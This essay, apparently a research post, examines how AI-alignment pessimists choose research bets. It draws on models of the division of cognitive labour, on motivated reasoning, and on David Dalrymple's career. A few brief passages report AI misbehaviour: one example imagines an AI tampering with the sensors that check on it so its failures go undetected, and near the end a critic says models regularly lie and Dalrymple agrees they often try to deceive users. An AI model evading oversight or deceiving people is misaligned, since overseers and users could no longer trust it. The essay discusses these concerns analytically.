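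Ruthenis wants researchers to start from their own account of the danger, discard the approaches that make no sense on that account, and then look for the smallest project that would still be enough to solve alignment. A project can be so concrete that its findings about one present-day model don't apply to later ones, or too abstract to connect with practice in time. People with different beliefs about AI will disagree about which projects are too concrete or too abstract, and Ruthenis concedes that his own theory must look out of touch to anyone who thinks today's models need only a little more scale to become dangerous.

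The zero is less alarming in an expected-value calculation. Nobody knows beforehand which problems are irrelevant, so a researcher should multiply her likely output by the chance that the problem matters. Suppose she would be three times as productive on a familiar problem as on an unfamiliar one. If the familiar problem has a 10% chance of mattering and the unfamiliar one has a 50% chance, she should choose the unfamiliar one, because 3 × 0.1 is less than 0.5. If the familiar problem's chance is 20%, she should stay with it. Ruthenis is right whenever the problems' chances of mattering differ by a larger factor than her productivity on them.

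Vladimir Nesov argued in the comments against searching for a single best direction. Under uncertainty, Nesov argued, one can only estimate a good distribution of the world's effort across all the directions and see which get less than their share. A researcher with no preferences should choose one of those, but real researchers have preferences and should give them some weight, because people may be much more productive on work they like.

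Ruthenis answered that neglect alone is little reason to pursue a research direction. Hardly anyone studies the Bible for insights into alignment, but that doesn't mean more people should. Nesov, however, meant neglect relative to the right amount of effort, so if the right amount of Bible study is none, it isn't neglected in his sense.

Nesov is right about the kind of decision this is, but a researcher who follows his advice still has to compare the bets, because the right distribution of people depends on how good each bet is. Her comparison can be rougher, since she only needs to know which bets are short of people, but even that is hard to judge. For example, a few hundred people work on emulation, and the right number could be 50 or 5,000.

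### How a group should divide itself

Philosophers of science have built mathematical models of the kind of distribution that Nesov had in mind. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a day in 1787. In the morning, the evidence favours the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, by 51 to 49. At noon, Antoine Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist always worked on the better-supported theory, all of them would switch theories as soon as they heard the result. Each chemist would be acting rationally, but the community would be abandoning a theory almost as likely to be true as its rival.

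Kitcher's simplest model has two methods for solving one problem, at most one of which will work. Each method has a ceiling, which is its chance of success with unlimited labour. Each extra person brings the method closer to its ceiling, but by less than the person before. With *n* people,

chance of success = *P* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *P* is the ceiling and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to labour.

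Suppose there are ten researchers and *k* is 0.2. Method A has a ceiling of 10% and Method B has a ceiling of 5%. The group's chance of solving the problem depends on how it divides:

| People on Method A | People on Method B | Chance that one of the methods works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.6% |
| 9 | 1 | 9.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 5 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 10 | 4.3% |

A researcher who asks only which method is more likely to work will choose Method A. If all ten do this, the group has an 8.6% chance of success. The tenth person adds 0.3 percentage points to Method A's chance, but would have added 0.9 points as the first person on Method B. The group does best when three of the ten work on Method B, even though all of them consider it less promising.

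In general, a group of *N* people should divide when ln(*P*_A/*P*_B) is less than *kN*. Here ln(*P*_A/*P*_B) is 0.69 and *kN* is 2, so the group should clearly divide. Dividing makes more sense when the group is large, when a few people can make real progress on a method, or when the methods are about equally promising.

Kitcher also found that selfish scientists can do better than high-minded ones. Suppose each of the ten wants a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. They will avoid a crowded method. Nine settle on Method A and one on Method B, because the one on Method B has a 0.91% chance of the prize and would have only 0.86% as the tenth person on Method A. The group's chance of success is 9.3%, higher than if all ten had chosen the likelier method.

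*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) uses a similar argument to defend the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. It argues that the custom steers researchers among programmes in a way that benefits society. *Novelty vs. Replicability* (Romero 2017) objects that this defence depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the custom discourages scientists from checking one another's results.

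Pessimists shouldn't need a prize to join Method B, because they want to avert the catastrophe no matter who gets the credit. A pessimist who calculates marginal value will join it for the good of the group. Kitcher calls such people "altruistically rational", meaning they will pursue an idea they consider inferior when this helps the community reach its goal.

Training can produce the same division without any calculation. Kitcher's model leaves out differences in talent, but they are easy to add. If seven of the ten researchers trained in Method A and three in Method B, and they all stay with the method they know, the group reaches the best split. In this case, sorting by expertise helps the whole field as well as making each person more productive.

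### Doubts about the models

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, point out that the models of Kitcher and Strevens need to assume, unrealistically, that every scientist knows how many people are working on each project and that all scientists agree about each project's chances. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier project and a harder one, and relaxed the assumptions in turn.

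They first limited how many colleagues' choices each scientist could see. When scientists could see only half the distance needed to see everyone, most chose the easier project, although the best split had most on the harder one. When they could see less than about 30% of that distance, nobody chose the harder project. Disagreement about how easy the projects were did less damage, putting up to 12% of the 500 scientists on the wrong project, usually the easier one. In a group of 50, about 17% were instead on the harder project when they belonged on the easier one.

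Pessimists probably satisfy the first assumption better than most scientists do, because several lines of agent theory have ten people or fewer. But they clearly disagree about the chances. The simulated scientists differed moderately about how much labour a project needed, whereas pessimists differ about whether some bets could work at all. Disagreements this large could spread people across the bets more evenly than is ideal, or leave some bets with nobody, and the simulations don't show which is more likely.

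In Kevin Zollman's models from 2007 and 2010, scientists repeatedly use one of two methods, see how often it succeeds for them and for the colleagues they talk to, and switch to whichever looks better. In a closely connected group, a run of bad luck can persuade everyone to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Groups that communicate less take longer to agree but are right more often.

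Zollman uses research on stomach ulcers as an example. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs because it used a stain that doesn't show the relevant species well. Most researchers then abandoned the correct theory, that bacteria cause ulcers, for over twenty years. The delay might have been shorter if a few more specialists had been too attached to the theory to believe the study. In Zollman's model too, strong initial beliefs help keep a minority method in use, and people can get such beliefs from their training. But groups whose members were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree on the better method.

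Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. They found that isolation helped only when there were few researchers, little data at a time and a small difference between the methods. Zollman had given the two methods success rates of 50% and 50.1%, and in many cases even a slightly larger gap removed the benefit. In easier conditions, communicating less only slowed the researchers down.

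Long-shot bets have few researchers and little data, so they might fall within that narrow range. The bigger problem is that every scientist in the model has a stream of successes and failures to learn from. No one can count how often a reprogenetics project has prevented a catastrophe, so a mistaken specialist might stay stubborn and never see the kind of evidence that eventually settled the question of ulcers.

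*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) uses a different kind of model, in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches and higher points represent more important findings. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. A group of 400 followers explored 17% of the worthwhile approaches, while 400 mavericks explored 90% in a fifth of the time. Adding ten mavericks to 100 followers roughly doubled the group's progress, from 7% to 15%.

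Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, checked the program behind this result, which had looked like strong support for people who pick unfashionable bets, and found errors in two of the three search strategies. The simulated independent scientists in the comparison group stood still 98% of the time on flat ground, where they should have been exploring. Groups of ten did not always find both peaks, and those that did took an average of 6,075 steps, compared with 249 for scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill and then climbed it. Alexander and colleagues still think that dividing labour has obvious benefits, such as making use of unequal skill and talent, but they deny that the landscape model shows any further benefit from mixing followers and mavericks.

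In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, Thoma (2014) built a landscape model in which dividing labour helps only if scientists are flexible enough to change topic and know enough about work unlike their own. The benefit grows as they become more flexible and better informed. This counts against dividing labour by training alone, since the benefit disappears when specialists can do only what they trained for. According to Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, diversity helps only when problems are hard enough, as alignment presumably is.

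Kitcher's basic point doesn't depend on these simulations. If each extra person adds less than the one before, a large group shouldn't put everyone on its favourite method. The models are much less useful for showing that real people who follow their skills and tastes will arrive at a good split on their own.

### When training leaves a bet empty

Choosing by training spreads people well across the bets only if they happen to have trained in roughly the right proportions. Nobody considered superhuman AI when deciding how many geneticists to train. The people who worry about AI also aren't a random sample of the professions, because they heard the argument through particular clubs, websites and friends. If the worry spreads mainly among mathematicians and programmers, and they all stay with what they know, agent theory and formal methods will fill up first, and reprogenetics and emulation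 will stay short of people, however promising they are.

Suppose all ten researchers in the earlier example had trained in Method A. If they all follow their training and work on Method A, they have an 8.6% chance of success. One of them should retrain for Method B even if she would be only a third as effective there as a properly trained person, because she would add slightly more as the only researcher on Method B than as the tenth on Method A. Whatever she loses while she learns reduces that gain.

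This calculation assumes that one person working alone can achieve something. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. In his formula for these, if five people are enough to achieve everything a method can, the first contributes about 10% of the total and the third about 30%. A mathematician considering whether to start a stem-cell project alone may rightly conclude that she would achieve little. If four others separately reach the same conclusion, nobody works on the project, although the five would have done well together.

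Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move several people at once. For long-shot bets, a donor or an organisation's founder could do the same by promising five salaries before anybody has to give up an old career. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that individual choices alone don't produce a good division of labour, and that institutions have to plan whom they train and recruit because changing methods always takes some effort.

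Pessimists can staff a biological bet by recruiting geneticists as well as by retraining worried mathematicians. It may be easier to persuade a geneticist that AI is dangerous than to teach a mathematician genetics. A geneticist could also help for other reasons, such as preventing inherited disease, without having any opinion about AI. A pessimist with no relevant skill might then do more for reprogenetics by recruiting or raising money than by working in a laboratory.

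Some tasks have no established profession to recruit from. Nobody has yet solved the problem of giving engineered cells the right chemical marks, and agent theory has no settled methods that a newcomer could already have mastered. Everyone who takes up such work is partly a beginner, so differences in past training are a weaker reason to leave it to someone else, and a person's skill depends more on how quickly they can learn.

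## The view that familiar tools come first and reasons afterwards

A geneticist who says she works on reprogenetics because she can do the most good there may actually work on it because she likes being a geneticist, and she might not know this herself.

There are good reasons to suspect that a pessimist's expertise shapes her choice of research bet. If she moved from experimental work to agent theory, she would lose her colleagues, her reputation and the pleasure of being good at her job, and would spend years as a beginner. These losses are certain and immediate, while the benefit is a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, which she could never observe. If she stays, people she respects will praise each successful experiment. Habit, identity and reward all favour staying, so it would be surprising if she judged that bet impartially.

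### Motivated reasoning and its limit

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviews psychological experiments on how people's goals affect their reasoning. People who want an accurate answer use the methods they think best, while those who want a particular answer search their memory for beliefs and rules of inference that would support it, and sometimes build new theories to do so. They don't notice that the search is biased, so they feel objective.

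But people can't believe whatever they like. They try to construct a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and give up the conclusion they want if they can't. In one experiment, introverts and extraverts both rated themselves as more extraverted after hearing that extraversion was beneficial than after hearing the same about introversion. Yet the extraverts rated themselves well above the introverts either way, presumably because people's memories of their own behavior limited how far they could shift their ratings.

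This limit probably does little to restrain pessimists. Nobody remembers reprogenetics leading to safe AI or failing to, and all four bets have arguments that look adequate. Benson-Tilsen remarks in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that people deceive themselves more easily about dangers that are abstract, distant and hard to check than about concrete, near ones. He is referring to AI developers, but the benefits of a long-shot bet are just as abstract and distant.

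The choice of rule can be biased too. In a standard puzzle, participants learn that a witness saw a green car in a hit-and-run accident, and they also learn what proportion of cars are green. They usually ignore that proportion, but participants told to answer as the lawyer for the company that owns the green cars used it. When judging someone else's bet, but not their own, a pessimist might likewise remember that most ambitious research projects fail.

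Effort also affects people's estimates. In two experiments, participants thought they were more likely to have to take a test if they had worked hard to prepare for it, or expected to. In one of them, the work changed participants' predictions about themselves on a six-point scale, but not the percentage they gave for other people in the same situation. Kunda suggests that the bias may affect how people interpret a probability rather than the probability itself. If so, a donor might get a less biased answer by asking a backer for a percentage than by asking whether the bet is promising.

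Prior beliefs, rather than wishes, could explain many of these results. For example, smokers doubted an official report on the dangers of smoking, but they may already have thought smoking was fairly safe. Kunda tried to separate the two explanations by having people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably held similar beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risks as less serious. Without a comparison like this, an observer can't tell whether a mathematician rates agent theory highly because she wants to or because of what she learned in her training.

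People who expect to justify their judgments to others tend to reason more carefully, but in two of the studies they did so only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. A researcher who first has to defend her bet after working on it for five years may therefore not reason about it any more carefully.

### Tools, sunk costs and selection

Familiar tools can also influence people who don't want any particular answer. In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan called this the law of the instrument, and illustrated it with a small boy who, given a hammer, finds that everything needs pounding. In a passage reprinted in *Give a Small Boy a Hammer* (2011), Kaplan describes psychologists selecting trainee pilots. One interviews the candidates, another gives them projective tests and a third applies statistics to questionnaires. Each frames the problem so that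 it calls for the method he knows.

In the psychologist Abraham Maslow's better-known version, from 1966, the person's only tool is a hammer, which suggests that learning to use other tools would help. A mathematician may think alignment lacks definitions because that is the only part of the problem she can see. If so, learning some neuroscience should change her view. A motivated reasoner would instead use the neuroscience to find new objections to brain emulation.

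Kaplan didn't think the law was entirely bad. He agreed with the philosopher Charles Peirce that someone with an idea should push it as hard as he can and let others restrain him. He objected only when enthusiasts for one method denied that other methods were science. By that standard, an agent theorist may ignore biology, but she would be wrong to tell donors that biologists aren't really working on the problem. Kaplan also wrote of "trained incapacity", meaning that the better people know one way of doing something, the harder they find it to learn another. Some reluctance to retrain is therefore reasonable.

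The sunk cost fallacy is a different mistake, in which people continue something because they have already put time or money into it that they can't recover. If a researcher spent ten years learning to verify software, her skills are a good reason to stay in formal methods, but the time she spent is not. She can separate the two by imagining that she had acquired the same skills overnight. If she would then feel free to leave, she is staying because of the sunk cost.

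People can end up working on bets that suit their training without anyone reasoning badly, because those who make no progress tend to leave. Suppose 100 mathematicians and 100 biologists each choose between agent theory and reprogenetics by tossing a coin. Each year, 10% of the people whose training suits their bet quit, as do 40% of those whose training doesn't. After three years, agent theory has about 36 mathematicians and 11 biologists, and reprogenetics has about 36 biologists and 11 mathematicians. An observer would find about three-quarters of the remaining people in the field they trained for, and might wrongly conclude that they had chosen their bets to keep using familiar tools, when they had all chosen at random.

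### Why researchers might settle on easy problems

Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of the ones that matter, and he attributes this to selection. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see.

In his example, Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. She learns why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. He soon has small results to show, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that he is producing something, but not whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. The field fills up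 with people like Bob because people who reason as well as Alice leave.

Selection can act on theories as well as people. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to build powerful AI but needs a safety strategy. One expert's theory rules out racing, while another's permits it if read loosely. The company adopts a version of the second theory that is even more favorable to racing. That theory gains a company's backing even though neither expert has changed their mind to please anyone. Donors could select among long-shot bets in the same way, by funding whichever one resembles the industry that made them rich.

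Wentworth's other model, "flinching away", describes how one person thinks. Carol is working on the same problem as Alice when she realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which could make its failures undetectable. She wonders whether the problem can be solved without relying on the sensors, sees no way to start, and within seconds returns to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that the full problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that the easier version is still useful, or that near-term AI will solve the rest. But Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers how to justify it, because her friends treat her work as useful.

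The evidence for flinching is mostly anecdotal, and readers of the post disagreed about it. One doubted that flinching happens, since researchers gain status by pointing out new difficulties. Another replied that five years earlier people had admitted almost openly that they found the real problems too hard and needed to eat and have friends. A third, who deliberately brings students to a point where they don't know how to proceed, finds that they go quiet and believes the real thinking starts then.

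Wentworth also claims that someone who flinches can always find a rationalisation, and will soon find another if an opponent refutes the first. This claim is stronger than the experiments Kunda reviews support. In one, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read a study of whether it deters crime. The study swayed both groups at first, and those who disliked its conclusion resisted it only after the experimenters gave them criticisms of the study. People seem to accept unwelcome evidence when they have no answer to it. But pessimists rarely lack an answer, because critics have already published objections to every bet.

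If every defence counts as a rationalisation, Carol also has no way to show that she isn't rationalising, even if she is right. Work on an easier problem sometimes helps with a harder one. Settling whether hers does requires an argument about her particular work, which Wentworth leaves to other posts.

People who back long-shot bets have chosen hard problems on purpose, but they can still avoid the harder parts of a bet. Someone in reprogenetics who has no idea how to give an engineered cell the right chemical marks might work on polygenic scores instead. This could be avoidance or a sensible division of labour, since the bet also needs better scores.

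They may be more prone to the opposite failure, which is persisting with doomed approaches. One of Wentworth's readers guesses that alignment researchers have lost as much this way as by choosing easy approaches, and points to the leading research programmes of 2018, many of which have made little progress. Someone who expects no success for decades can go a long time without seeing anything discouraging.

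Another reader directed the charge back at Wentworth by rewriting his story about the company. In this version, a physicist turned alignment researcher named John, who regularly reminds himself that only physicists do real work, has to write a post-mortem of the field. To engage carefully with other people's research, he would have to understand it first, so he chooses to dismiss it provocatively, which he can do from an armchair.

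Wentworth does mathematical theory, and his preference for recruiting physicists suits his skills just as debate suits Bob's. He could still be right about physicists. But he too works where he can make progress, among people who value his work, so an outsider couldn't use his two models to tell him apart from the researchers he criticises.

### Suspicious convergence

Effective altruists call a related argument "suspicious convergence". In the usual example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too.

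It would be a remarkable coincidence if the research bet with the highest expected value were also the one that best suited a researcher's prior expertise. Even when two qualities tend to go together, the same thing rarely ranks first in both. Fast runners tend to throw well, for instance, but the best sprinter is seldom the best discus thrower. Elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other, and among the many people who run nearly as fast, somebody probably throws better. The coincidence is less surprising when there are few candidates or when the two qualities are almost the same.

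Your training has little to do with how hard alignment is or what would solve it. If it is unrelated to which bet is best for the world, and there are only four bets, the chance that the best one is the one you trained for is one in four, so it isn't very suspicious if a single geneticist ranks reprogenetics first. With twenty options, including treaties and ordinary alignment research, the chance falls to one in twenty.

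The argument is stronger against a whole community. Suppose ten people trained for each of the four bets, and all forty say that their own bet is best for the world. At most ten can be right. Each of the forty therefore has reason to doubt their own choice, even though none of them can tell who is right.

None of this counts against the claim that a bet is the best one for its backer. The claim becomes suspect when the backer extends it to everyone, for example when advising a donor.

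Even then, the explanation may be innocent. The backer may have trained for the bet after deciding that it was best, or may know things that outsiders don't. One way to test for bias is to compare people who learned genetics before they heard about the danger from AI with people who learned it afterwards. If both groups know the same facts but rank reprogenetics differently, then something besides knowledge is affecting at least one group's ranking. But people who take up genetics after hearing about AI may do so because they already favour reprogenetics, which would spoil the comparison.

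Another warning sign is a large change of belief that barely changes a person's plans. Someone who comes to think that AI may kill everyone, and then concludes that the best response is the career she already had, should ask whether she stopped thinking too early. She may have explained how her field could help and noted that the alternatives are speculative, without checking whether her own plan is any less so.

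### Deference and social ties

Some pessimists may choose a bet mainly because people they trust recommend it or work on it, rather than because of its value or their own expertise. The first reason Benson-Tilsen gives in *HIA and X-risk part 1* is that Yudkowsky, whom he considers the best thinker on how to reduce the danger from AI, favours amplification. He adds that almost everyone else he somewhat trusts on the subject seems to agree.

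Deference is often sensible, since no one person can check every argument about genetics, neuroscience and AI. But people who defer risk counting the same opinion several times. Suppose each independent endorsement from a trusted friend should double the odds that a bet is good. Five independent endorsements should then multiply the odds by 32, but if four of the friends got their opinion from the fifth, the five endorsements together should only double the odds. People also tend to trust those who already agree with them, which makes the agreement even less informative.

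Deference can lead people to abandon a research bet as well as to take it up. A commenter on Wentworth's post, whom MIRI had once supported, says that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that anything resembling its work on agent theory was doomed. Another commenter suggests that donors who trust MIRI should fund research according to forecasts of how much MIRI will like it in five years. In such a community, one organisation's change of mind could lead people from several professions to change their bets at once, without any new technical result.

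Friendship can have the same effect without anyone deferring. A researcher between jobs hears about her friends' projects, and one of those projects may have a vacancy. If choices follow social ties, people should cluster by employer and circle of friends more than by degree subject. Social ties and degree subject are hard to separate, because mathematicians mostly know other mathematicians.

### Replies to the charge

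The charge of motivated reasoning applies at least as well to mainstream researchers. *What just happened?* argues that "pragmatic" alignment researchers helped the three leading AI companies push towards human-level AI in the name of safety. A researcher whose salary comes from such a company has an obvious motive to believe that present methods will work. Money is a weaker explanation for most long-shot bets, because few pay as well, and identity may explain more. One researcher who disagrees with much of the mainstream warns others like him against settling into the role of an outsider who says interesting things but makes no real progress.

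In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies the subject, says that motives can steer careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists are sometimes prone to this. He also warns that people may see motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them.

Benson-Tilsen runs this risk when he doubts the sincerity of some of his critics. He argues that if they really believed that society turns extra intelligence into extra danger, they would be trying to fix society, and most of them aren't. But someone could believe this and have no idea how to fix society. By the same test, most people who say that AI may kill everyone would count as insincere, because they haven't changed jobs.

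Motivated reasoning doesn't show that a bet is bad, either, since a biased person's arguments may be sound. But an outsider who has checked them should still make some allowance for bias, because an advocate chooses which arguments to present. An estate agent could list ten real attractions of a house and leave out the damp, and a buyer who confirmed all ten would still overrate it. A donor can partly correct for this by asking the backers of each bet what is wrong with the others. Benson-Tilsen's objections to emulation, for example, are more useful here than his case for reprogenetics.

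### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could be true of the same person. Sunk cost would look much the same as motivated reasoning in the evidence, so the table groups them together. The explanations differ most on how people respond to evidence against their bet, and on the people who left.

| Explanation | Career changes | Stated reasons | Reaction to new evidence | Agreement among people with the same training |
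|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the problem | People change bets when their beliefs change, even if they have to retrain | The reasons came before the choice and lead to it | They revise their ranking of the bets, and move if it changes enough | Only as far as their training gave them the same beliefs |
| Skill and research taste | Most moves are to places where the same skills are scarce | "This is the best bet for me"; they may send donors elsewhere | They move if another bet proves better by more than their advantage in skill | Strong on where to work, weaker on which bet is best for the world |
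| Motivated reasoning and sunk cost | Rare, and rarer the more people have invested | The reasons came after the choice, and new ones replace any that fail | They criticise unwelcome evidence more harshly, and give way when they have no answer to it | Strong on both where to work and which bet is best for the world |
| Law of the instrument | People move after learning a new tool | They describe the problem in terms of the tool they know | They respond to evidence their training equips them to understand and miss the rest | Strong on what the problem is |
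| Selection | Many people leave early because they got nowhere | Sincere, both from those who stay and from those who leave | Individuals respond normally, but the people who remain are those who found something to do | Weak among newcomers, strong among those who stay |
| Deference and social ties | Groups move together, after a leader or their friends | They cite people they trust or repeat those people's arguments | They react little until the people they trust react | Weak, unless they also share a social circle |

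## What the careers of the bets' backers show

David Dalrymple has worked on two of the four bets, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen left one bet for another in a field he had never trained in. Both have explained their choices at length, so their careers are a good test of whether pessimists choose bets by expected value or by prior expertise.

### Dalrymple and the worm

Dalrymple, who writes online as "davidad", started in computing. According to his CV, he took degrees in mathematics and computer science, finished a master's at MIT on massively parallel computing at 16, and started a doctorate there in AI under Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. He took up neuroscience in 2010 and spent a year on a biophysics doctorate at Harvard, but finished neither doctorate. One of his guest lectures in Minsky's course was titled "Mind vs. Brain: Confessions of a Defector".

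His project Nemaload tried to emulate *C. elegans*, a transparent worm with 302 neurons. Biologists already had a map of how the neurons connect, but Dalrymple thought the map was little help by itself, like a circuit diagram that shows only the wires. He planned to engineer worms whose neurons glowed when active and responded to light. A machine could then trigger one neuron, record what the others did and use a statistical model to choose the next test, repeating the process thousands of times. The investor Peter Thiel paid for the work in 2012 and 2013, and Dalrymple coordinated labs at MIT, in San Francisco and in Vienna. He expected to finish in two or three years, and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020.

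The collaboration produced a paper in *Nature Methods*, according to Protocol Labs, a software company that later employed Dalrymple, but it did not produce an emulated worm. Dalrymple has said that he wouldn't have had to cancel the project when he did if he had started with $1 million. He later admitted that he had been overconfident that the work would be easy, and even more overconfident that other people would continue it. By his estimate, hardly anyone did between 2014 and 2017. Once or twice, an undergraduate on a summer internship looked into it for a month, and Dalrymple thinks this made up 3–8% of the world's effort.

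Dalrymple blames academic career incentives. A biologist can justify working full-time on a project if it needs progress in only one narrow speciality, will probably explain something new or give colleagues a useful method, and could plausibly lead to a medical treatment. Nemaload met none of these conditions. It needed advances in at least six areas, from genetic engineering to computer vision. Success would mainly have shown that neural activity encodes learned behaviour, which most biologists already believed. And the worm is a poor model of human brain disease. Partial results were of little use, because an emulation needs every part to work at once.

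Dalrymple didn't choose Nemaload as a bet against AI catastrophe. In 2012 he was commenting online that he wasn't worried about AI, because he expected very capable minds to converge on good values. He left because he ran out of money, not because he had changed his mind about alignment, and few other people had a reason to continue. His exit fits the selection explanation better than any of the others.

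### From fear of AI to formal methods

Dalrymple became worried in 2016 because of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He explains in a dialogue with an interviewer called Vals (Vals and davidad, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*) that AlphaGo persuaded him a machine could become dangerously good at strategy without acquiring any wisdom.

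His career changed more slowly than his beliefs. He caught up on AI safety as a summer fellow at MIRI in 2015 and did some research at its workshops over the next two years. But from 2017 he worked half-time at Protocol Labs, where he helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin, and he did not take a research post related to AI safety until 2021, at Oxford. He began there with the philosophical question of how to align AI with moral truth "in case that exists", then shifted to the engineering proposal that became Safeguarded AI. The belief account can explain the direction of this move, but not the five-year delay.

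By 2023 he was well placed to go back to emulation, having published on the physics of recording from neurons and on the cost of mapping brains. In *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines*, a talk at an emulation workshop, Dalrymple (2023) asked how anyone could emulate a human brain if powerful AI were only a decade away. His new plan was to use expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell brain tissue until light microscopes can pick out its fine structure, with fluorescent tags to show which receptors sit at each synapse. Researchers would practise on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in a laboratory. They would record a clump's activity while it was alive, then slice and scan it, and check whether a simulation built from the scan reproduced the recording. He called this the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human emulations before 2040, given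 unlimited funding.

In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, he estimates what the microscopes would cost:

1. A human brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swelling them elevenfold in each direction gives about 1.9 cubic metres.
2. One microscope scans about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
3. Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in ten years takes about 600,000 microscopes.
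4. At $200,000 each, they cost about $120 billion.

X-ray machines could do the scanning for about $3 billion, but they can't tell many kinds of tag apart. They would be enough only if a neuron's shape reveals which receptors it has, and nobody knows whether it does.

Dalrymple joined ARIA that same year to run what he called "a completely different plan". He wrote in a comment that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He added that he wasn't pursuing the idea partly because he thought even emulations that could learn wouldn't save the world.

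This counts against both sunk cost and motivated reasoning. He had spent years on emulation and could still argue for it in detail, yet he judged that it wouldn't achieve what he wanted. But he had studied mathematics and programming before he studied the brain, so he was moving to a field he already knew. ARIA was also offering him a programme with tens of millions of pounds, and nobody was offering $120 billion for microscopes.

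### Safeguarded AI changes course

Safeguarded AI originally had three parts: mathematical tools, AI systems trained to use them, and demonstrations in places such as power grids. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple describes dropping the second part. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He told colleagues that he would probably fund none of the teams applying to train specialised systems, because he now expected AI companies to develop many of the same abilities soon. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop the competition at once. Dalrymple quickly agreed, having not realised that he could do so that close to the deadline.

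He was reasoning about marginal value here and was willing to abandon a large part of his own design, which someone swayed by sunk costs would have defended.

The mathematics changed too, though less completely. Many teams had been developing formal languages for the programme using category theory, the mathematics of how structures combine. The mathematician John Baez reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), on his blog Azimuth, that Dalrymple had recently cut all but a few of these teams from the main project, leaving those he cut free to do what they liked. Dalrymple kept a software core for programming with category theory, a general theory of how to build systems out of smaller parts, and some worked examples.

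Dalrymple, the programme's director, lists applied category theory first among the subjects on his CV. When the programme dropped machine learning, it therefore kept the kind of mathematics he knew best, as the law of the instrument would predict. Choosing by marginal value would have led to the same decision, since AI companies were spending billions on better models and few other funders would pay for this mathematics. The cuts at least show that his preference for category theory had limits.

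The programme then cancelled the next round of demonstrations in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann's programme overview attributes the change to fast progress, which had falsified the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. If anyone can download such a system, it becomes less useful to show companies a safer way to offer theirs and more useful to harden the software it might attack.

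Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director in spring 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that directors normally serve three years, and Dalrymple had served almost that long, so the change does not by itself suggest a loss of faith.

### Dalrymple stops being a pessimist

Dalrymple, however, has lost much of his fear and no longer counts as a pessimist. In *Is there a natural abstraction of good?*, a dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, a critic of his optimism, he argues that the leading models came to understand what it means to be good sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He now considers alignment "much much easier than I had thought". He told Vals that the remaining risk is 5–8%, which he still finds unacceptable, and the full title of *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The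 Cognitive Revolution, puts it at 5%. He also thinks that letting AI systems improve themselves now does more good than harm.

Dalrymple says his confidence came back over the past year through talking to language models about morality, and he concedes that this would have made him very suspicious as recently as 2024. Alfour objects that the models regularly lie, and that people who spend many hours with anything start to adopt its associations and tastes. Dalrymple agrees that models often try to deceive their users, but he thinks they have the right concept and don't yet apply it reliably, like a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam.

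His new view is close to the one he held before 2012, and he is tempted to withdraw his retraction of his old comments. Evidence does seem to affect him, since AlphaGo moved him away from that view for most of a decade and left him somewhat less at ease, though a cynic could say that he has now found a reason to believe what he always wanted to.

He still supports formal methods and puts verified software and hardware first among his ways to reduce the risk, but now mainly as a defence against attacks by badly behaved AI systems. In 2024 the same methods were supposed to guarantee the safety of AI that might otherwise turn on everyone. The new reason is good, although keeping a method while replacing the reason for it naturally raises the suspicion of motivated reasoning. AI did become much better at attacking software, and a proof that a firewall has no exploitable flaw is useful whether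 or not most AI systems are aligned.

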